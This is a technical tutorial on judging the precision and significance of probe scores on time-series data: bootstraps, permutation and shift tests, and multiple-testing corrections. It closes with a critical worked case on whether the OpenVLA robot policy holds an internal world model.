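A clean split makes the score honest, but it doesn't say how precise the score is. Suppose that a probe's output $x$ has nothing to do with the target $y$, and that both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products $x_t y_t$ over $n$ steps. If each series fades at a constant rate, with autocorrelations $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ at one step, two products that are $j$ steps apart have a correlation of $(\rho_x \rho_y)^j$. The variance of the average is therefore

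$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{j \ge 1} (\rho_x \rho_y)^j\right) = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{1 + \rho_x \rho_y}{1 - \rho_x \rho_y}.$$

With independent samples it would be $1/n$. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would give the same precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \rho_x \rho_y}{1 + \rho_x \rho_y}.$$

If both autocorrelations are 0.98, 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Correlations of up to about 0.14 in either direction can then easily arise by chance, whereas 10,000 independent samples would rarely give more than 0.02.

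The formula depends on the product of the two autocorrelations, so the effective sample size is not reduced if either series has no autocorrelation. The residual target at a horizon of one step has this advantage when it resembles independent noise, as it often does. The formula also applies to the mean squared error if the probe's errors are Gaussian and their autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor with each step. The experimenter then uses the autocorrelation of the errors for both $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$.

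The formula can greatly overestimate the effective sample size when part of each series stays constant within an episode. For example, suppose there are 100 episodes of 100 steps each, and 90% of the variance in both series lies between episodes while the rest is independent noise. The autocorrelation at one step is 0.9, so the formula gives an effective sample size of about 1,050. The true value is about 120, not much more than the number of episodes.

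Overlapping targets have a similar effect on the errors. A random event at step 105 affects the outcome of every 30-step forecast made between steps 75 and 104. If the event was unpredictable, it adds to the error of all these forecasts, so errors stay correlated for about $K$ steps, whether the target is the raw state, the change or the residual. For the random walk, the effective sample size for the mean squared error is roughly $n$ divided by $2K/3$, which is about 500 for 10,000 steps with $K = 30$.

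Feghhi and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a t-test on squared errors from individual sentences. They point out that correlated errors make the standard error too small, which produces false positives. This did not threaten their main conclusions, which depended on finding no significant improvement, but it could invalidate a study's claim that it found one.

### The moving-block bootstrap

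A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the existing one and recomputing the score on each. The ordinary bootstrap draws single time steps, which treats them as independent. The moving-block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive steps, which preserves most of the dependence between neighbours.

1. Train the probe once, and record its prediction and the true target at each of the $n$ held-out steps.
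2. Choose a block length $L$. There are $n - L + 1$ possible blocks, which overlap.
3. Draw $n/L$ blocks at random, allowing repeats, and join them end to end.
4. Compute R² on the joined data, including a new mean for the denominator.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the confidence interval.

The block length has to be well above the number of steps over which the errors stay correlated. The next table shows how block length affects the interval for the mean squared error in the random-walk example, with a horizon of 30 steps and 10,000 held-out steps. Interval widths are given as percentages of the correct width.

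| Block length | Blocks per draw | Expected width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 30 | 333 | 87% |
| 100 | 100 | 96% |
| 300 | 33 | 99% |

A block as long as the horizon is still too short, because joining the blocks breaks much of the correlation between neighbouring errors. If the blocks are very long, there are too few to draw from, and the estimated width is unreliable. A length of about 100 is a good compromise in this example. In real data the errors may stay correlated for longer than $K$ steps, so the experimenter should try several lengths and check that the interval has stopped widening.

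If there are many episodes, drawing whole episodes is simpler, as Mahato and Ren recommend for tests on held-out data. With 100 test episodes, each draw consists of 100 episodes, some of them repeated. This preserves all dependence within an episode, including anything that stays constant throughout it, and requires no choice of block length. With only five episodes, the interval would be unreliable. Drawing blocks within the five would give a narrower interval, but it would apply only to those five episodes.

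The sampling unit should match the population the claim is about. Drawing episodes from five tasks measures uncertainty about new episodes of those tasks, not about a sixth task. For the brain recordings, Feghhi and colleagues report standard errors across participants to draw conclusions about people in general.

The experimenter should split the data before resampling episodes, because otherwise copies of the same episode can end up in both the training and test data and reintroduce leakage. If the probe is trained only once, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of training episodes. To include it, the experimenter can also resample the training episodes and retrain the probe each time.

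### Comparing two probes

Suppose a probe on the present state has an R² of 0.48, and a probe that also receives the representation has an R² of 0.52. Each score has a standard error of 0.03, so the 95% intervals run from 0.42 to 0.54 and from 0.46 to 0.58. The large overlap between these intervals doesn't mean that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both probes face the same test episodes, and an episode that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Their scores therefore rise and fall together from one bootstrap draw to the next. The variance of the difference is

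$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two scores. If they have a correlation of 0.95 across draws, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.01, and its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06. The improvement is small but clear.

To get this interval, the experimenter draws a sample of episodes, computes both scores on it, saves the difference, and repeats with a new draw. The same procedure works for partial R² and for comparing two layers. Checking whether separate intervals overlap is too strict, even when the scores are independent. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches 0.12, although a difference of 0.083 is already significant at the 5% level.

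A paired interval for two trained networks still applies only to those two networks. In Han and Qu's study, the two training runs with the same method differed by 0.03 in probe R². To claim that one training method produces more predictive representations than another, the experimenter has to train several networks with each method and treat each network as one observation.

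## Testing whether a probe beats chance

A probe can score above zero by luck, especially if there are few independent samples. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as high as the real one. The experimenter has to define what counts as chance, and this choice determines what a significant result means.

### The permutation test

The usual choice for probes is the permutation test, which breaks the pairing between representations and targets at random.

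1. Train the probe and record its held-out score.
2. Shuffle the targets, so that each representation gets the target of a randomly chosen sample.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled pairs and score it in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. Call this number $b$.
5. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the representations and the targets are unrelated. If it is true, and the order of the samples doesn't matter, the real pairing is equivalent to a random one, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ scores. With 19 shuffles, the real score would be the highest by chance in 1 of 20 cases, which gives p = 0.05. The 1 in the numerator counts the real pairing.

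With $B$ shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.01 for 100 shuffles and 0.001 for 1,000. A p-value at this minimum means only that no shuffle reached the real score. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, tested whether scalp electrodes can reveal which of five phrases a person is imagining. A simple decoder was right 31.5% of the time and a neural network 24.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. No shuffled run reached either score, so the p-value is 0.005 for the simple decoder and 0.020 for the network. The p-values differ only because they ran 200 shuffles for the decoder and 50 for the network, which they had to retrain each time.

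To get below the minimum without more shuffles, the experimenter has to assume a shape for the distribution of chance scores. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, do this for correlations between a sound and the brain activity of a listener. They transform each chance correlation $r$ into

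$$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

and fit a normal distribution with a mean of zero to the results. On average, the resulting significance thresholds differed by 0.5% from those of the full set of chance correlations, which had up to 100,000 entries. The further a p-value lies beyond the observed chance scores, the more it depends on the assumed shape.

### Refitting the probe or only rescoring it

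A faster version of the test trains the probe once, keeps its held-out predictions fixed, and shuffles only the held-out targets. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) used it in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* to test a network that predicts, from the magnetic fields around a volunteer's head, which digit he is silently repeating. Because nothing needed retraining, they could shuffle the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times.

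Shuffling the held-out targets while keeping the predictions fixed tests whether one probe's output is related to those targets. Refitting the probe after each shuffle tests the whole fitting procedure, including choices such as the ridge penalty, as long as the experimenter makes those choices again every time.

The two versions also compare the real R² with very different chance scores. Suppose the targets have mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictions have mean 0, variance $v$ and covariance $c$ with the targets. Then

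$$R^2 = 2c - v.$$

Shuffling the held-out targets brings $c$ close to zero, so the chance scores lie around $-v$. A probe with $v = 1$ and $c = 0.2$ has an R² of −0.6, which is worse than a constant guess. On 1,000 independent test samples, it would still beat almost every shuffle, since the shuffles all score close to −1. A significant result from the test with fixed predictions is therefore evidence that the predictions correlate with the targets, but R² may still be negative.

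A probe refitted on shuffled targets has little relation to fit, so its outputs stay close to the mean. A least-squares probe with 50 inputs and 1,000 independent training samples has an average R² of about −0.05 when the inputs don't predict the target. A score of −0.01 on the real targets may beat most of these chance scores and be significant too. In either version, a small p-value with a negative R² means that some relation exists but the probe is useless as a forecast.

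Refitting on shuffled labels can make p-values slightly too small. When Adeika and Osuagwu shuffled labels within each person, the retrained decoders scored slightly below guessing, for example 19.7% instead of 20%, so they relied on other tests to decide whether a decoder beat chance. One likely reason for the low scores is that a label that happens to be more common in the training data is then rarer in the test data. Shuffling the training and held-out targets separately prevents this imbalance.

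Some researchers shuffle only the training targets and score the probe against the real held-out targets, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider do with their control probes. Geirnaert and colleagues point out that this instead tests whether the model learned anything from training beyond what its design already favours. They prefer to keep the trained decoder fixed.

### Exchangeability

All these versions depend on exchangeability, which means that reordering the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Under the null hypothesis, this only needs to hold for either the representations or the targets. Exchangeability is plausible in the digit experiment because the digits appeared in pseudorandom order, so each shuffled order could just as well have been the real one.

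The time steps of an episode are not exchangeable. A room's temperature drifts slowly, but a shuffled copy of the recording jumps at every step. Two unrelated slow series often rise or fall together for long stretches, which a slow series and a shuffled one cannot do. The shuffled scores are therefore too close to zero, and an accidental match looks significant.

In the previous section's example, 10,000 steps were equivalent to only about 200 independent ones. Any correlation beyond about 0.02 in either direction is still significant at the 5% level under a permutation test, but two unrelated series have a correlation that large about 78% of the time.

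Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, measured an extreme case of the problem. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each the running total of independent random steps, and scored each pair by distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relations. For each of three walk lengths, they generated 300 pairs, ran 199 shuffles on each pair, and rejected the null hypothesis if p was at most 0.05. As a control, they repeated the test on the walks' individual steps (the innovations), which are exchangeable.

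| Length of each series | False rejections, random walks | False rejections, innovations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.0% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

A valid test would reject in about 5% of cases, as this one does for the innovations. Zhu and Xie prove that the false rejection rate approaches 100% at any significance level as the walks get longer, because the shuffled scores shrink towards zero and the real ones don't. In a separate simulation with 5,000 steps, the average distance correlation between unrelated walks was still 0.50, compared with 0.025 for their innovations.

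Differencing the two series makes the test valid here, but Zhu and Xie note that it then tests their increments rather than their levels. In probing, changes over more than one step overlap, so using them as the target does not restore exchangeability.

### Shuffles that keep the order in time

The most direct fix is to exchange whole episodes. The experimenter pairs the representations from one episode with the targets from another, step by step, and cuts the longer episode to the length of the shorter. Each series keeps its order, so an accidental match between two slow series is as likely in the exchanged pairs as in the real ones. The episodes must be independent and of the same kind, so the experimenter should exchange them only within a task. If all episodes follow a similar schedule, the exchanged pairs do too, and a representation that encodes only elapsed time will score no better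 on the real pairs than on the exchanged ones.

The number of test episodes limits how small the p-value can be. Five episodes have 120 possible orders, so p can't fall below 1/120, or about 0.008. With three episodes the minimum is 1/6, so no result can be significant at the 5% level.

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used the same idea for probes that recognise dementia from recordings of brain activity. Because a diagnosis applies to a whole person, Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people and gave every four-second segment of a person's recording the same shuffled diagnosis. For seizures, which come and go, Zare shuffled the segment labels within each person. This may make the range of chance scores too narrow, because segments from the same seizure are neighbours and share a label.

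**Circular shifts.** A single long recording has no episodes to exchange, but the experimenter can shift the targets by a random number of steps and move those that run off the end to the beginning. This preserves the targets' autocorrelation except where the original end meets the original beginning. The method also helps with several episodes, if the experimenter shifts each one separately. The targets then stay in their own episode, so a probe that only recognises the episode scores as well on the shifted targets as on the real ones.

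Small circular shifts are a problem because they leave the series almost aligned. Geirnaert and colleagues compared four ways of producing chance scores, using brain recordings of 121 people who listened to a 15-minute story. A decoder reconstructed features of the speech from brain activity, and the score was the correlation between the reconstructed and true features in five-second windows. For the loudness of the speech, circular shifts gave a broad distribution of chance scores with a nonzero mean and a second peak at high correlations. Loudness stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, which is also the furthest a circular shift can move it within a five-second window. Many shifted copies therefore keep part of the real match, so the test can miss a real relation. Geirnaert and colleagues estimate that a window would have to be at least 4.25 minutes long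 to allow 100 independent shifts.

Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution. The paper adopted a method that compares the reconstruction with a real segment from another part of the story, which works like exchanging episodes. It stresses that each method tests a different null hypothesis, so none is best for every purpose.

**Harris's shift test.** Instead of wrapping the series around, Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, uses only the middle of one series and slides the other past it, from $-N$ to $N$ steps. Let $m$ be the number of shifts that score at least as high as no shift at all, including the unshifted position itself. If the series are unrelated and the one that slides is stationary, then for any whole number $M$ from 1 to $N + 1$

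$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{N + 1}.$$

Among any $N + 1$ consecutive positions, at most $M$ can rank in the top $M$ of all positions within $N$ steps of their own. By stationarity, each position is equally likely to rank this high, so the probability for any given position is at most $M/(N+1)$.

The bound holds for any score and any amount of autocorrelation. Its drawback is that it counts only $N + 1$ of the test's $2N + 1$ positions. Counting all of them is valid if $N$ is very large, but for a finite $N$ it can double the false-positive rate in the worst case. Harris simulated pairs of two-state series with 300 steps and $N = 19$, where the unshifted score has to be the highest of 39 for significance at the 5% level. This happened in 10 of 1,000 simulations with unrelated series and in 869 of 1,000 with related ones.

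*False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for circular shifts. The false-positive rate stays close to the nominal level if both series are stationary, distant parts of each series are nearly independent, and no short stretch has much influence on the score. The proof covers a slightly stricter p-value, but the ordinary one performed about the same in simulations.

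They also tried the method on the share prices of Nvidia and AMD. They paired 100 days of one company's prices with 100 days of the other's, choosing the dates independently so that the two series would be unrelated. The test produced far too many false positives, because prices behave much like random walks and 100 days is too short for their dependence on earlier prices to fade. The test worked as intended on daily returns, which are relative price changes.

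Stationarity is also doubtful for robots. An arm that starts at rest and ends at a bin has different typical positions early and late in an episode. A time shift breaks this link between position and elapsed time, so a representation that encodes only elapsed time can look significant. Exchanging episodes is better in this case.

### The wrong null hypothesis

Even a valid test of whether the representation and the future state are related can't show that the representation predicts more than a copy of the present would. A representation that only copies the present passes easily, as it does with the shuffled targets in the section on baselines. Because the present is related to the future, the null hypothesis is already false, and a good test will reject it given enough data.

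In the running example with an autocorrelation of 0.98, a copy of the present value has an R² of 0.96 for the next value, and swapping episodes will almost never match that. When the target is the change, regression to the mean gives an R² of only 0.01, which is a correlation of 0.1. This is still significant with 10,000 steps, because one-step changes in this process are almost independent and chance correlations therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.01. Both p-values will be at their minimum, although the predictive information is zero.

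Shift tests don't solve this either, but plotting the correlation against the shift can help. If a probe is trained to predict ten steps ahead but only reads the present, its output matches the targets best when the targets are shifted back ten steps. Ignoring sampling noise, 21 positions then give a correlation at least as high as the real one. Harris's test therefore does not reject at the 5% level until $N$ reaches 419, and from then on it rejects even though the probe only reads the present.

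The null hypothesis that matters for prediction is

$$P(s_{t+K} \mid b_t, h_t) = P(s_{t+K} \mid b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the full baseline: the present state, elapsed time, the task and the chosen action. Once the baseline is known, the representation must add nothing. If $b_t$ is just the present state, this is the same as zero predictive information.

### Conditional randomisation

*Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes a general way to test such a hypothesis. The experimenter holds some of the data fixed and redraws the rest from its distribution under the null hypothesis, given the fixed part.

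In one of their simulated tasks, a signal appears once the subject has gone a random time between 0.5 and 1 second without pressing a button. The next press earns a reward. The null hypothesis is that the subject notices rewards but not signals. An ordinary randomisation test would redraw all the signal times freely, which tests whether signals and presses are unrelated. But they are related even if the null hypothesis is true, because presses affect when the signal appears.

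Harris and Miller instead hold all presses and rewards fixed. In each round of the task, they redraw the waiting time from the values that would have made the same press earn the reward. These values are longer than every earlier gap between presses in that round and shorter than the last gap. Harris and Miller then compare the real average reaction time with the averages computed from the redrawn waiting times. For two simulated strategies that ignored the signal, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 48 and 45 of 1,000 simulations, close to the nominal 5%. For a strategy that used the signal, it did so in 997.

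The test is exact for any score and any sample size, provided the redrawing accounts for everything held fixed, including later events. In a second task, redrawing each signal from past events alone gave false rejections when the score was the correlation between a signal and the subject's next choice.

Conditional randomisation is impossible if the variables held fixed determine the ones to be redrawn. For example, if there are two possible signals and only correct choices earn a reward, the choice and the reward together determine the signal, so the signal cannot be redrawn. The same problem arises for a network without memory whose input is exactly the present state. Its representation is a fixed function of that state, so the null hypothesis is true by definition. If a probe still improves on the baseline, the network has only made information in the state easier to extract.

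### A test that holds the present fixed

For a network with memory, one exact test requires the distribution of the network's representations given the baseline, which the experimenter rarely knows. If the baseline takes only a few values, as in a small grid world, the experimenter can instead pick one time step from each episode and shuffle the future states among episodes with the same baseline value. This test is also exact, because those future states are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. A representation that only copies the present has no advantage in this test, because it is the same for every episode in a group.

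Positions and angles rarely repeat exactly, so continuous states need an approximation. One option is to combine the residuals described in the section on baselines with the exchange of episodes.

1. Residualise both the future state and the representation on $b_t$, using two models fitted on the training episodes.
2. Train the probe to predict the residual target from the residual representation, and record its held-out R².
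3. Exchange the residual representations between episodes of the same task, keeping their order in time. Training episodes trade only with training episodes, and held-out episodes only with held-out ones.
4. Refit the probe and score it again. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and compute p as before.

In the running example, a representation that only copies the present has no residual apart from estimation error, so the test should reject only by chance. A representation that also contains a signal for half of the next innovation has a residual R² of 0.5, which is far above the scores from exchanged episodes if there are enough episodes.

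The test depends on the accuracy of the two models in step 1. As with any residual target, a weak forecast or measurement noise in the present state can make a representation that only copies the present state look predictive.

A network's memory causes a subtler problem, related to Harris and Miller's warning about ordinary randomisation. If the network stores information about recent surprises, its later representations depend on earlier residual targets. Exchanging episodes removes this dependence, even though the dependence can exist when the null hypothesis is true. The score isn't biased upwards, because it compares only representations and targets from matching time steps, but its spread under the null hypothesis may differ from its spread after the exchange. With thousands of short episodes, the experimenter can avoid this problem by using one random time step from each.

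### Many probes, many tests

An experimenter who probes 32 layers and reports the best one has run 32 tests. If the tests were independent and every null hypothesis were true, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real probability is lower, but the experimenter would have to measure how much lower.

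One solution is to choose the layer on validation episodes and run a single test on episodes not used to choose it. Kwon and colleagues chose the size of their network this way. The chosen size averaged 26.8% on the validation data and 22.6% on the test data. Some of that gap may come from selecting the best score, but the two sets also came from different recording runs.

**The maximum-statistic test** uses the same data for selection and testing.

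1. Apply one shuffle to all layers at once, and compute every layer's score.
2. Save only the highest of these scores.
3. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. For each layer, count how many of the saved maxima are at least as high as its real score, and compute p as usual.

Each layer's score must now exceed the highest of 32 chance scores. Because all layers share the same shuffle, the maxima reflect how similar the layers are, and the correction is no stricter than necessary. If chance scores vary more for some probes than for others, for example because the horizons differ, the experimenter should first express each score in standard deviations above its own chance average. Otherwise the most variable probe determines the threshold for all of them.

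**Corrections to the p-values** don't require joint shuffling. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Liang and colleagues use it to search for events at many points in time. Holm's method is never stricter. It compares the smallest of $M$ p-values with $0.05/M$, the next with $0.05/(M-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods limit the probability of even one false positive to 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

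The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits something else, the expected share of false positives among the significant results (the false discovery rate). It compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.05k/M$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way. Here is how the methods treat five p-values:

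| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

Adeika and Osuagwu applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to decoders that they trained on one person and tested on another. None of the 482 train–test pairs remained significant. Without the correction, we would expect about 24 pairs to pass the 5% level by chance.

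The smallest possible p-value matters here too. With 100 shuffles it is 0.0099, which is too large to pass the first Holm threshold if there are more than five tests. For 100 probes, Holm's method would need at least 1,999 shuffles to find any of them significant. With only 100 shuffles, the Benjamini–Hochberg method would need at least 20 of the 100 probes to reach the minimum p-value before it found any significant. The maximum-statistic test avoids this problem because each of its p-values already includes the correction.

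**Testing only the promising probes** undoes these corrections. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 probes on representations that contain no information about the targets. Because of overfitting, only 20 probes have a positive held-out R², and the experimenter tests only those. About five of the 100 will have a p-value of 0.05 or lower, and all five will be among the 20, so about a quarter of the tests will be false positives instead of 5%. Correcting for 20 tests isn't enough, because those probes were selected from 100 by their scores. The correction has to count every probe that the experimenter could have picked.

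**Multiplying p-values** is also wrong. If ten layers each have p = 0.05, the product is about $10^{-13}$. But if the layers are near copies of each other, tested on the same episodes, the combined p-value should still be about 0.05. The product is not a p-value even for independent tests. Two independent p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, but chance gives a product that small or smaller about 60% of the time. To test all layers together, the experimenter can use their average score as the test statistic and recompute it for every shuffle.

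### A small p and a large effect

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the relation. In the digit experiment, the network was right 22.6% of the time, and none of the 100,000 shuffles came close to that accuracy. But an accuracy of 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, would also have given a p-value below 0.01. With 10,000 independent samples, a probe with an R² below 0.001 can be significant at the 5% level.

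Two probes with R² values of 0.01 and 0.9 can have the same p-value if no shuffle scored as high as either one, so p-values are not a useful way to compare layers or networks. The partial R² measures how much the representation adds to the baseline, and its bootstrap interval shows how precise that estimate is.

A high score can also be weak evidence. Geirnaert and colleagues filtered the loudness of speech until only frequencies between 1 and 1.1 hertz remained. This signal is close to a sine wave and carries hardly any information about the speech, yet decoding it gave one of the highest correlations of their eight features. A decoder only has to get the timing of the wave right, which often happens by chance. Two sine waves with the same frequency and random timing have a correlation above 0.7 in a quarter of cases.

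## A worked case: state changes in the robot policy OpenVLA

Molinari and colleagues asked whether a robot policy that learns only to output movements also represents how the scene will change. They concluded that OpenVLA contains an internal world model. How strongly their results support this conclusion depends on the five choices listed in the first section.

### The policy

Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built OpenVLA from existing parts. Two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, convert a camera image into vectors, one for each patch. A small network converts these into the format of word vectors, and the language model Llama 2 processes them together with an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". The output is seven numbers that describe a movement of the gripper.

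Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA by imitation on 970,000 recorded episodes from real robots, with a loss that depended only on how well it reproduced the recorded movements. Molinari and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a product of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. OpenVLA's training never included the results of its own actions, so an internal world model would be even more surprising.

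The policy also has no memory. It receives a single image and the instruction at each step (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025), so it can't tell how fast the arm is moving unless a still image shows it. Molinari and colleagues also tried giving their probes a window of past steps, but the probes overfit and did not improve.

### The experiment and its results

The data were 400 episodes from LIBERO, with 66,931 time steps, or about 167 per episode. In LIBERO's recordings, people steer a simulated robot arm through four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite uses the same objects in different layouts, Object uses different objects in the same layout, Goal keeps the scene and changes the task, and Long contains longer tasks. OpenVLA was trained only on data from real robots, so the simulated scenes were new to it.

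Molinari and colleagues represented the state as a single embedding, $e_t$, the average of the vectors of all image patches. They trained probes to predict the change $e_{t+K} - e_t$ at horizons $K$ of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps, because they considered a positive R² on the next embedding trivial. They probed layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, using shallow networks and Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights.

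As a baseline, the study trained probes on the present embedding. A probe might learn how scenes usually change during its own training, and it should then score about as well on the embedding as on the activations. The study therefore took a higher score on the activations as evidence that OpenVLA itself adds predictive information.

The table shows the test R² of the best probe on the activations. All sixteen of these probes are linear.

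| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.334 | 0.515 |
| Goal | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| Spatial | 0.137 | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.621 |
| Object | 0.183 | 0.320 | 0.551 | 0.667 |

Molinari and colleagues report that probes on the activations outperform probes on the embeddings, and that the middle layers work best. For state changes over one step, though, layer 7 was best in every suite. Over thirty steps, layer 15 was best in three suites and layer 22 in the fourth. Layer 30, close to the output, was never the best layer.

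Molinari and colleagues also compared OpenVLA with an early version of the model and with versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. In the early version, probes on the embeddings sometimes predicted state changes better than probes on the activations. In the fine-tuned versions, probes on the activations usually did better, but by a smaller margin than in OpenVLA. They conclude that the world model emerges as training progresses and that diverse training data matter more than task-specific data.

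The comparison with the early version is weak evidence for emergence. The study calls this version "v01", which is almost certainly the released model OpenVLA v0.1. According to the model card, OpenVLA's developers trained v0.1 separately for development. It has only one of the two image encoders, uses Vicuna instead of Llama 2 as its language model, and was trained on 800,000 episodes instead of 970,000. Any of these differences could explain the result. A proper test of emergence would need several checkpoints from the same training run.

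Molinari and colleagues also refer to each model's embeddings. If each model's own encoder supplied the target as well as the baseline, the probes on different models were trained to predict different quantities, so their R² values are not comparable.

The paper also includes a theorem about the Koopman operator, which describes how functions of a system's state evolve over time. According to the theorem, a linear estimate of this operator becomes exact with unlimited features and unlimited data from an ergodic system, meaning one whose long-run averages don't depend on where it starts. This is a reason to try linear probes, but it doesn't help determine whether one layer's activations contain more information about the future than the embedding does. Robot episodes also don't fit the ergodicity assumption well, because they end when the task is done.

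### How much regression to the mean could explain

The scores rise steeply with the horizon. Molinari and colleagues use Allan variance to attribute this rise to noise, which matters most at one step. The noise is presumably jitter in the embedding, which may shift erratically when the arm moves a little. It can't be ordinary camera noise, because the images come from a simulator.

The share of the rise that regression to the mean could explain depends on how quickly the embedding becomes uncorrelated with its earlier values. The next table shows the R² we would get by predicting the change from the present value alone if the embedding were stationary and its autocorrelation shrank by the same factor at every step.

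| Autocorrelation at one step | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The study's best score rose by 0.41 to 0.48, depending on the suite, as the horizon grew from one step to thirty. Regression to the mean would account for about half of this rise if the autocorrelation were 0.98, and for nearly all of it at 0.90. The numbers in the bottom row are within 0.04 of the real scores for the Long suite at every horizon. This match may well be a coincidence, because a smoothly moving arm probably changes the image more slowly than an autocorrelation of 0.90 implies.

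The autocorrelation within episodes would narrow this down. Molinari and colleagues plot the cosine similarity between $e_t$ and $e_{t+K}$, which is related but can't replace the autocorrelation. All the images show a table and a robot arm, so their embeddings have a large part in common, and the cosine similarity stays high even if everything else changes.

If a state is stationary and doesn't oscillate, regression to the mean can't produce an R² above 0.5. All four scores at thirty steps exceed this limit, by about 0.02 for Long and Goal, 0.12 for Spatial and 0.17 for Object. But robot episodes are not stationary. They follow a rough schedule, and thirty steps is nearly a fifth of an average episode, so a probe can predict a lot about where the arm will be thirty steps later from an image of it halfway to a bowl.

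The reported decline beyond about 100 steps doesn't settle the matter either. In an average episode, only the first 67 steps are followed by at least 100 more, and shorter episodes contribute even fewer. The samples at long horizons therefore differ from those at short ones.

The probe on the embedding is the right correction for these effects. Its input is $e_t$ itself, so it can use regression to the mean at least as well as a probe on the activations can, and it also has access to the arm's position. The rise with the horizon is therefore not evidence about OpenVLA by itself. The relevant measure is the gap between the two probes at each horizon.

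The gap is meaningful only if both probes are fully trained. All sixteen best probes used a learning rate of 0.00001 with Adam, a training procedure that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update. If the embeddings have smaller values than the activations, their probes need larger weights and so more updates. Molinari and colleagues argue that the probes were not undertrained, because the training scores were higher than the test scores. But a probe can overfit some patterns before it has learned others. Fitting the probes with ridge regression would remove the doubt, because it has an exact solution.

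### What the activations have that the embedding lacks

Because OpenVLA has no memory, its activations depend only on the current image and the instruction, apart from any randomness in choosing the movement. If the activations really are more predictive than the embedding, it is because the embedding leaves out part of the input or because OpenVLA has made something in the input easier to extract.

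The embedding leaves out the instruction. This matters most in the Goal suite, where the same scene can lead to ten different tasks. At the start of an episode, the image hardly shows whether the arm will move towards the bowl or the wine bottle, but the instruction does. A network could retain the instruction without forecasting anything. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* studied three robot policies, including a variant of OpenVLA, and found that their internal representations distinguish instructions with 99.3% accuracy. Yet the policies succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one. A probe could therefore use the instruction to predict a change even if the policy itself ignores it.

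The averaged activations may contain information about the instruction, depending on which positions are averaged. Llama 2 is a causal network, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions. If the image comes before the instruction, the activations at the image patches can't contain information about the instruction. The average would then contain it only if it also covered the instruction's words, as an average over the whole sequence would.

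Averaging also discards detail from the image. The average of the 256 patches (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025) retains some information about what is in the scene but less about where it is. OpenVLA processes the patches separately, so it can compute the distance between the gripper and a cup before any averaging. A probe on the activations could then do better simply because the activations describe the present scene more precisely. A baseline that uses the separate patches, compressed to a manageable number of coordinates, would test this.

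The chosen movement is another candidate. The arm is the main thing that moves in these scenes, so its next movement largely determines the next change in the image. The next movement is only one of the thirty in a thirty-step interval, but it still indicates the arm's direction. Molinari and colleagues compare the activations only with the embedding, and their appendices add no baseline that includes the movement.

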